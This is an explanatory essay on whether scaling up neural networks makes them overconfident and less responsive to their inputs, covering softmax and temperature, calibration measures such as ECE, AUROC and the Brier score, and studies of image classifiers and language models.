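# Whether scale makes neural networks overconfident and insensitive to their inputs

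## The claim and its three parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm tunes on examples until the function gives useful answers. Image classifiers are neural networks, and so are the language models behind ChatGPT and similar products. Over the past fifteen years developers have made these networks much larger, and accuracy has mostly risen with size. But a network also attaches a probability to each answer, and anyone who relies on the answer, such as a radiologist, needs that probability to be about right too. On one pessimistic view, larger networks compress their inputs, settle into a few stable internal states, respond less to changes in those inputs, and therefore give their own answers too high a probability.

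That is several claims in one, and taking them apart requires some background on how a network gets from an input to a probability.

### From input to probability

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes them on. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible output. In an image classifier, the outputs are classes such as "cat" and "dog". In a language model, they are tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next in the text.

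Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the logit of output k, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 3, 1 and 0.

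| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

The answer is "cat" at both temperatures, but the confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen answer, falls from 84% to 63%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses this property to correct classifiers' confidence after training. Changing T doesn't affect accuracy, because it never changes which output is most probable. The drawback is that the gaps between logits can also grow, raising confidence, while the network's answers stay the same.

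Nearly all current language models are transformers, and for them one more piece of anatomy matters. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token of the text, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then computes two things from the stream and adds both to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

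The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector into logits, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer's output therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because every layer's contribution passes through the residual stream, it is a natural place to look for compression or stable states. Researchers can also overwrite the vector and measure how much the output changes.

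### Three premises

A network is overconfident on a set of questions if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example if it averages 90% confidence but gets 75% of the answers right. Under this definition, the compound claim reduces to three premises.

- **(A)** Larger networks respond less to differences in their inputs.
- **(B)** Such insensitivity makes a network overconfident.
- **(C)** Larger networks are more overconfident.

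The compression and the stable internal states belong under A because they are proposed reasons why the response to the input would shrink. If A and B are both true, we have reason to expect C.

The claim draws mostly on two findings. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the day were badly overconfident, and that larger ones were more so. In 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues reported in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that language models have regions of activation space where small changes barely alter the output, and that the borders of these regions sharpen as models grow. The link between the findings is a conjecture, because Guo and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to the input and Janiak and colleagues did not measure calibration.

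*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) comes closest to stating the conjecture. It describes errors that are confident, wrong and stable under small disturbances, and lists attractor-like dynamics (a pull back toward the same state after a disturbance) and compression among the possible mechanisms. Okutomi offers these as hypotheses that experiments on three open models "motivate, but do not establish", and declines to extrapolate to larger models, so the claim about size is missing even here.

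### Useful and harmful insensitivity

Premise A sounds like bad news. Whether it is depends on which differences a network ignores.

In a school math problem, two cars start at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. A good model should give the same answer if the problem is reworded: "Two cities lie 300 km apart. A car leaves each of them for the other at the same time, one at 60 km/h and one at 70." This useful kind of insensitivity is called invariance. But a small change to the original, replacing "toward each other" with "away from each other", means the cars never meet. A model that still answers 2.3 hours is insensitive in the harmful sense.

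Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define this distinction formally in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They assume an oracle, in practice a human judge, that gives the correct answer o(x) for every input x. A change Δx is a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and semantic if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). A network can then fail in two ways: its output changes under a nuisance change, or stays the same under a semantic one. They showed that the second failure can be extreme by using a classifier whose layers they could run backwards to build pictures with the visible content of one image and exactly the logits of another, so that the object in the picture changed while all one thousand class probabilities stayed the same.

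The altered car problem comes from *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 158 pairs of short text problems of this sort in Chinese. Across the 25 model configurations tested, the average score fell by 52 points out of 100 from the original problems to the altered ones. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 86 to 30. To check whether the models had taken the odd phrase for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant, Yan and colleagues added a notice that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. The average drop was still 47 points. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the failure is not confined to weak systems.

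Language models also react to changes that should make no difference, so they are not insensitive to everything. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives the example of a maths problem about four books on a shelf, reworded in four ways that leave the correct answer unchanged. One of the rewordings changed the answer of Microsoft's model Phi-4 from right to wrong. Other rewordings turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which trivial changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

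A single number for "input sensitivity" would hide the difference between input changes that should affect the output and those that shouldn't. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the two separately for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It records how much the score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and how much it drops when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. Premise A needs the same distinction. If larger networks only became steadier under paraphrase, A would be true but harmless. To support the pessimistic view, A must mean that larger networks respond less to differences that change the right answer.

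That narrower version also explains why B is attractive. A model might justifiably give "2.3 hours" a probability of 95% on the original car problem. If the changed phrase has no effect on the output, the model gives the same 95% to an answer that is now wrong.

### How the premises come apart

Still, C could be true with A and B both false. Training rewards a classifier for putting a high probability on the right answer, usually by using the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. Once a network gets nearly all of its training images right, it can lower the loss further just by enlarging its logits. In the example above, doubling the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.980 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. This confidence is justified on the training images, because the answers are right. But the network makes more mistakes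 on new images, where its logits are just as inflated, so it is overconfident there. Guo and colleagues suggest that larger networks inflate their logits more because they have more capacity to fit the training set, although they add that they "cannot claim causality".

If all logits double, any given change of input also changes the logits twice as much, so this explanation doesn't require a network that ignores its input. The response measured in the probabilities might still shrink, because the softmax output can change little when confidence is already near 1. But in that case the high confidence causes the insensitivity, which is the reverse of premise B.

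A can also be true without C. Suppose 50% of a set of pictures show cats, 30% dogs and 20% foxes, and a network outputs exactly those three probabilities for every picture. The network ignores its input completely, but it is not overconfident, because it always answers "cat" with 50% confidence and is right half the time. If larger networks drifted toward this behaviour, A would be true and C would be false. The example also shows that B is not a general law, but it leaves open whether B describes a tendency of the networks that people actually train.

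C can't be assumed either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that the best were well calibrated compared with earlier models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer classifiers are underconfident on familiar kinds of images, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies.

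### What "larger" means, and why size is hard to isolate

Premises A and C both use the word "larger". Premise B does not, so researchers can test it on networks of a single size. A network can be larger in width, which in a transformer is the length of the residual stream vector, or in depth, which is the number of layers. The parameter count of a standard transformer grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. Training can also be larger, with more data or more compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).

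There is no reason to expect every way of enlarging a network, such as adding layers or widening them, to have the same effect. Extra depth seems to be used mostly for narrowing down candidates for the next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, examined eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and divided the layers of each into three stretches. The opening layers set up the candidates, the middle layers narrow them down, and the final layers produce the chosen token. In deeper models, the middle stretch took up most of the additional layers, while the two ends grew little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the second half change the residual stream much less than those in the first.

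In practice, though, developers tend to change several things together. These are the models in which Janiak and colleagues studied the effect of size, from the OLMo family of the Allen Institute for AI and the Qwen2 family of Alibaba:

| Model | Width | Layers | Attention heads | Same matrix for embedding and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| OLMo-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | No |
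| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 24 | 14 | Yes |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 12 | Yes |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 28 | No |

The larger OLMo model has twice the width and depth of the smaller one, and unlike the smaller one, it doesn't share a matrix between input and output. Comparing Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2-7B comes closer to isolating width, since both have 28 layers, but their attention heads differ and only the smaller model shares the matrix. Janiak and colleagues also found that the borders of stable regions sharpen as a model of fixed size is trained on more text, so if a larger model was also trained for longer, either difference could explain its sharper borders.

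Comparing models only within one family helps, up to a point. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the largest activation each model produces, which rises with parameter count in most families. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it falls from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter model, then rises at 27 billion. The paper notes that differences in training or recipe can push individual models off the trend. In a family with only three sizes, one such deviation can hide a trend or make one appear.

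Language models also go through post-training, a later round of training on instructions, human preferences or rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A small text predictor and a large assistant differ in training as well as size. Researchers mostly cannot compare the strongest commercial models by size, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Most of the evidence on size therefore comes from open model families and from small image classifiers that researchers can train themselves, varying depth or width while holding the other fixed.

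## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Premise C, that larger networks are more overconfident, is a claim about averages. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is overconfident, since a well-calibrated model gets one in ten such answers wrong. Researchers therefore record a model's confidence in many answers and compare it with how often those answers are right.

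### Calibration error and the signed gap

Let C be the confidence a model gives its answer to a question drawn at random from some set. The model is perfectly calibrated on that set if, for every value p that C takes,

P(answer is right | C = p) = p

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. This definition covers only the answer the model chooses. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also gives a stricter definition that covers the whole list of probabilities. Under it, 11% of the pictures that a classifier rates 84% cat, 11% dog and 4% fox must be dogs. The weaker definition is enough for measuring overconfidence, which concerns the chosen answer.

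Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a model may never give exactly 0.8137 twice. Researchers get around this by sorting the answers into bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and comparing mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with fuller bins counting for more. The root-mean-square form squares the gaps before averaging them, so that one large gap weighs more than several small ones:

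RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b/N) · (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Both formulas throw away the direction of the gap. A model that gives every answer 85% and gets 75% right has an ECE of 0.10. So does a model that gives every answer 65% and gets 75% right, although it is underconfident. A model can also be 10 points too confident on half of its answers and 10 points too unsure on the other half. Its ECE is again 0.10, and on average it is not overconfident at all. To find out whether a model is overconfident, one has to keep the sign:

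overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as this difference. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that ECE is at least the absolute value of the signed gap. A low ECE therefore rules out a large degree of overconfidence on the questions tested, but a high ECE does not show that a model is overconfident.

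### A worked example

A model answers 100 questions. It gives 70 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 56 of those are right. It gives the other 30 a confidence of 0.60, and 18 of those are right. Accuracy is 80% among the confident answers and 60% among the rest, so all of the error comes from the confident ones:

ECE = 0.7 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.105

The root-mean-square error is √(0.7 × 0.15²), or about 0.125. Mean confidence is 0.845 and accuracy is 0.74, so the signed gap is +0.105. This gap equals the ECE because neither bin is underconfident.

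The model's confidence still carries some information, since its 0.95 answers are right more often than its 0.60 answers. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The example has 74 right and 26 wrong answers, which make 1,924 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 672 of them, and the two answers have equal confidence in 1,000. AUROC is therefore (672 + 500)/1,924, or about 0.61.

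In the next example, the answers stay the same and only the confidence changes. The table also includes the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

| Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 70 answers, 0.60 on 30 | +0.105 | 0.105 | 0.61 | 0.200 |
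| 0.80 on 70 answers, 0.60 on 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.184 |
| 0.74 on all 100 answers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |

Lowering confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 removes the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Shen proves that no strictly increasing adjustment changes AUROC. Such adjustments can correct the level of a model's confidence, but they can't improve how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

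The constant confidence of 0.74 also has zero calibration error, although it is the same for every question. Like the classifier that always answers "cat" with 50% confidence, it shows that confidence can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the input completely. Such confidence has no discrimination, because it cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the Brier score is harder to game in this way, since only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it. In the table, the constant has a worse Brier score than the corrected confidences, as it should, but a better one than the original confidences, which are more informative than the constant but less well calibrated. Because the Brier score combines informativeness and calibration, a reader can't tell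 from it alone which of the two is poor.

### Reading a language model's confidence

There are several ways to read a language model's confidence, and they can disagree.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is its output probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. For longer answers, researchers can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35, so they often correct for length. Even then, the result applies to only one wording of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which split the probability of a single answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and comparing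 the probabilities of "True" and "False". All of these methods need access to the probabilities, which many deployed systems don't provide.

Researchers can measure stated confidence from text alone by asking the model for a number, but the numbers are rather crude. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Some of a model's apparent overconfidence also comes from the scale it is given. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0–20, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 0.08 to 0.05 while accuracy stayed about the same.

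Measuring agreement among samples takes the most work of these methods. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. If 12 of 16 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.75. A second language model usually does the grouping, and it can make mistakes. The method also assumes that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty, an assumption that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes explicit. This is debatable, because raising the sampling temperature widens the spread without changing anything the model has learned.

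Developers could settle some of this by publishing calibration results, but they mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### One model, three readings

Matta and colleagues applied all three methods to the same model, Alibaba's Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They took 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and sampled 16 answers to each. For stated confidence, they asked the model in a follow-up message for the probability that the answer was correct. For output probabilities, they used the "True" or "False" check. For agreement, they counted the share of the 16 answers with the same meaning. They measured root-mean-square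 calibration error with 20 bins.

| Source of the confidence | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The measures give very different results even for a single model on a single set of questions. Stated confidence and the probability of "True" clustered near 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence had a root-mean-square error of about 0.78, the same as a model would have if it claimed 100% every time and was right 22% of the time. This error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but with scores this close to 1, an error that large can only be overconfidence. Agreement scores were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 and separated right from wrong answers far better.

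The stated confidences were also inconsistent with one another. At most one of several incompatible answers to a question can be right, so the probabilities of all the possible answers should add up to 1. Matta and colleagues found that the stated confidences missed this total by 5.1 on average, about as much as if a model gave six incompatible answers and called each nearly certain.

Agreement also had problems as a measure of confidence. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as asking for the birthplace of a film's director, which requires first identifying the director. Supplying the director's name makes the question easier, so confidence should rise or stay the same. Confidence measured by agreement fell in 31% of cases. Stated confidence fell in only 4.9%, but this is weak evidence that it is the better measure, because nearly all its scores were close to 1 and so had little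 room to differ.

Some of the 31% is probably due to chance, because two questions on which a model is equally sure will often produce slightly different shares among 16 answers. Matta and colleagues argue that their findings are not sampling noise, and show that another inconsistency, between paraphrases of a question, grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't test the 31% itself.

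One of the smaller models they tested, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, is an example of the constant predictor. The calibration error of its stated confidence was exactly zero because, judging by its other scores, it gave a confidence of 0 for every answer and got every answer wrong.

### Faults of the binned measures

ECE depends on how one draws the bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 88% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 82% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero, although every confidence is off by 6 points. Wide bins hide more errors of this kind.

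Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer answers, so chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy where none exist. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the size of this effect for a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins and n answers, the measured squared error averages about K/(6n), although the true error is zero. For 15 bins and 100 answers, that is 0.025, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.16. With 10,000 answers, the root-mean-square error falls to about 0.016. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample size, so no fixed number suits every study. Matta and colleagues used only 200 questions per task to compare models of different sizes and to compare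 a model with and without preference training.

ECE depends even more on the choice of bins when stated confidences pile up, because a small shift in a bin's edge can then move hundreds of answers at once. Dai and Wang used different bins to calculate ECE from the same set of GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins that each held the same number of answers. A difference of 0.03 between a small model in one study and a large model in another would therefore mean little if the studies had binned their answers differently.

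Several newer measures do without bins. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidences instead of cutting the scale into pieces. Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by confidence and multiply the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

Here cᵢ is the confidence of the i-th answer in the sorted list, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a calibrated model, the errors scatter around zero and the products cancel out. If the model is overconfident in some region, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. On four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, this estimate came closer than the binned ones to a reference value from 50,000 reviews. But Chatterjee and Barber also show that no method can estimate the true calibration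 error accurately for every possible pattern of errors. The measure also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because two positive errors have a positive product too.

Most published values of expected calibration error also lack a margin of error, a problem that *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) addresses. A simpler way to measure overconfidence is the signed gap, which needs no bins and has a margin of error that is easy to calculate. In the worked example, the gap is 0.105 with a standard error of about 0.043, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 100 answers.

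Measured calibration still depends on the question set. Shen measured an ECE of 0.023 for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and 0.129 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the worked example, the constant predictor's confidence of 0.74 matches its average accuracy over all 100 questions, but it is 14 points too high for the 30 questions on which accuracy is 60%. The predictor would be overconfident on a test made up only of such questions. Insensitivity can thus make a model overconfident when the questions get harder, because its confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy.

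### How accuracy alone moves calibration error

Every calibration measure depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and accuracy nearly always differs between a small model and a large one. If a small model gives every answer 90% confidence and 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.30. If a larger version also gives every answer 90% but gets 85% right, its ECE is 0.05. The larger model is much better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

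Shen's measurements look much like this. The study covers eleven post-trained open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all asked to state their confidence. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on ARC-Challenge:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
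| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

ECE fell by a factor of about twenty from the smallest model to the largest, but median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose toward a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models became more cautious. AUROC rose only to 0.655 in this family. On the same questions, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a fairly low ECE of 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.509, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

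The pattern also appears in other models and with other measures of confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which tests language models' knowledge of facts, also found that calibration error falls as accuracy rises. It attributes the better calibration of larger models mainly to their accuracy.

One reason to expect this is that confidence cannot exceed 1, so the signed gap cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 40 points, and a model that is right 99% of the time by at most 1 point. At 99% accuracy, calibration error hardly distinguishes a useful confidence signal from a useless one. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an example from Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. On clean images it was right 99% of the time, and both its stated confidence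 and an internal confidence signal looked well calibrated. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance, while the internal signal had an AUROC of 0.92.

A fall in ECE with size is therefore evidence against premise C as stated, since the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed. It is weak evidence about the mechanism behind the pessimistic view, because a model whose confidence barely responds to the question would show the same fall if its accuracy improved. A comparison of model sizes needs to report mean confidence and accuracy separately, along with AUROC, to distinguish these cases. Preferably, it would also include questions hard enough that the larger model still makes many mistakes.

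## Network size and overconfidence in image classifiers

The idea that larger networks are more overconfident comes mainly from experiments with small images. Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, with 45,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. (In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, as the layers of a transformer add to the residual stream.) LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%.

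These two networks differ in much more than size, so Guo and colleagues also trained two series of ResNets, changing only the depth in one and only the width in the other. Every layer in the first series had 64 filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. In the second series, they kept the depth at 14 layers and varied the width by changing the number of filters per layer. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

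Better accuracy can't explain this result, since higher accuracy at the same confidence would have lowered an overconfident network's ECE. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that another of the CIFAR-100 networks, a 32-layer Wide ResNet, averaged 87% confidence and 72% accuracy. This 15-point gap equals the network's ECE of 15.0%, so practically all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

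The effect was much weaker on other data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, ECE was 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the 110-layer ResNet. A 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, had an ECE of 5.5%. That is a third of the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100.

### How logits grow after the network fits its training images

Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a network can lower its training loss by enlarging its logits once its training answers are right. An example with two classes shows what this does to new images. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, the gap between the two logits:

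confidence = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a right answer and m + ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a wrong one. Suppose a network gets all of its training images and 90% of new images right, and has the same margin on every image. This is what happens as the margin grows:

| Margin | Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 90% |
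| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 90% |

In the table, the training loss falls as the margin grows, so the training algorithm keeps enlarging the margin. The loss on new images is lowest at a margin of 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. Beyond that point, the network becomes overconfident, although its answers stay the same.

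The example also suggests why size would matter. A network too small to fit its training set might get 10% of the training images wrong. Its training loss would then follow the column for new images, and training would stop enlarging the margin at 2.2. If the network were large enough to fit every training image, training would keep enlarging the margin past that point.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training set, they cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth. Test error and test loss dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, test loss rose again while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The probabilities therefore got worse while accuracy was still improving slightly, whereas in the table accuracy has stopped improving.

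Guo and colleagues also tested weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages large logits. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay kept reducing ECE well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They note that developers of large networks had come to use little of it. Randomly skipping layers during training gave an ECE of 12.7% instead of 16.5% at the same depth. A network's overconfidence therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on its size.

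### Temperature scaling

If inflated logits cause the overconfidence, shrinking them should reduce it. Temperature scaling divides the trained network's logits by a temperature T, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out images, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. In the example above, a network with a margin of 8 needs T = 3.6, which brings the margin back to 2.2 and confidence back to 90%.

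Guo and colleagues obtained these results with a single T for each network:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |

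Correcting the 110-layer ResNet with a single number removed 92% of its calibration error and left it better calibrated than LeNet. More flexible corrections did no better. Guo and colleagues also fitted a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal. A full matrix overfit the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

This doesn't rule out insensitivity as a cause of the overconfidence, because temperature scaling can also correct the average confidence of a network that misses differences between its inputs. But it fits poorly with premise B, because dividing the logits by a T above 1 improved these networks' calibration while making the logits respond less to every change in the input.

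### Larger classifiers and unfamiliar images

By 2021, the best image classifiers were much larger, and several no longer used convolutions, the sliding filters of LeNet and ResNet. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google, tested whether the old trend still held. These are the main families in which they could compare sizes:

| Family | Design | Parameters |
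|---|---|---|
| BiT | ResNet, pretrained on large labelled datasets | 26–937 million |
| ViT | Transformer that treats patches of the image as tokens | 87–633 million |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers only | 60–590 million |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNet variant, pretrained to predict social media hashtags | 88–829 million |
| SimCLR | ResNet, pretrained without labels | 26–384 million |

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the larger models in most families had a slightly higher ECE. A larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. The largest BiT has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its error rate was 8 percentage points lower and its ECE 0.009 higher. In the ResNeXt-WSL family, error rate and ECE both fell as the models got larger.

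Even this small rise isn't quite evidence for premise C, because it appears most consistently after temperature scaling, which removes most of the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. The remaining error is mostly a mismatch at particular levels of confidence, which can include underconfidence. The choice of bins probably didn't create the rise. Minderer and colleagues show that using many bins inflates ECE more for less accurate models, so their 100 bins would tend to hide a worsening with size.

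They then tested the classifiers on images unlike the training data (distribution shift). One test set contains images damaged by blur, pixelation and similar effects at five strengths, and others contain drawings, sculptures or photographs that had fooled an earlier ResNet. As the damage got worse, the trend reversed in most families, and the larger models became better calibrated than the smaller ones. This counts directly against premise C. But the larger models also stayed more accurate, so their better calibration may come from accuracy, as it did in Shen's language models.

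Architecture explained more of the difference in calibration than size did. At equal accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and no size of BiT could match ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration. Minderer and colleagues suspect that this is due to how the networks handle spatial structure, but they did not test this. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. The smallest BiT had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Longer pretraining had an effect more like that of greater size, lowering one BiT model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raising its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

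For most users, the extra accuracy matters more than the lost calibration. Minderer and colleagues calculated the losses from decisions when a model can hand the cases it is unsure about to someone else, such as a doctor. Relying on the largest BiT led to smaller losses than relying on the smallest, even when the doctor took over up to 70% of cases.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies hardly disagree on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues' 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 1.9% after temperature scaling, about the same as the smallest BiT model, although the studies binned their predictions differently. The high calibration errors came from CIFAR-100, which has 450 training pictures per class, compared with about 1,300 in ImageNet. A large network can fit a set this small almost perfectly, and then its logits keep growing. Wang also lists scarce training data as a cause of overconfidence,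 especially in networks with many parameters.

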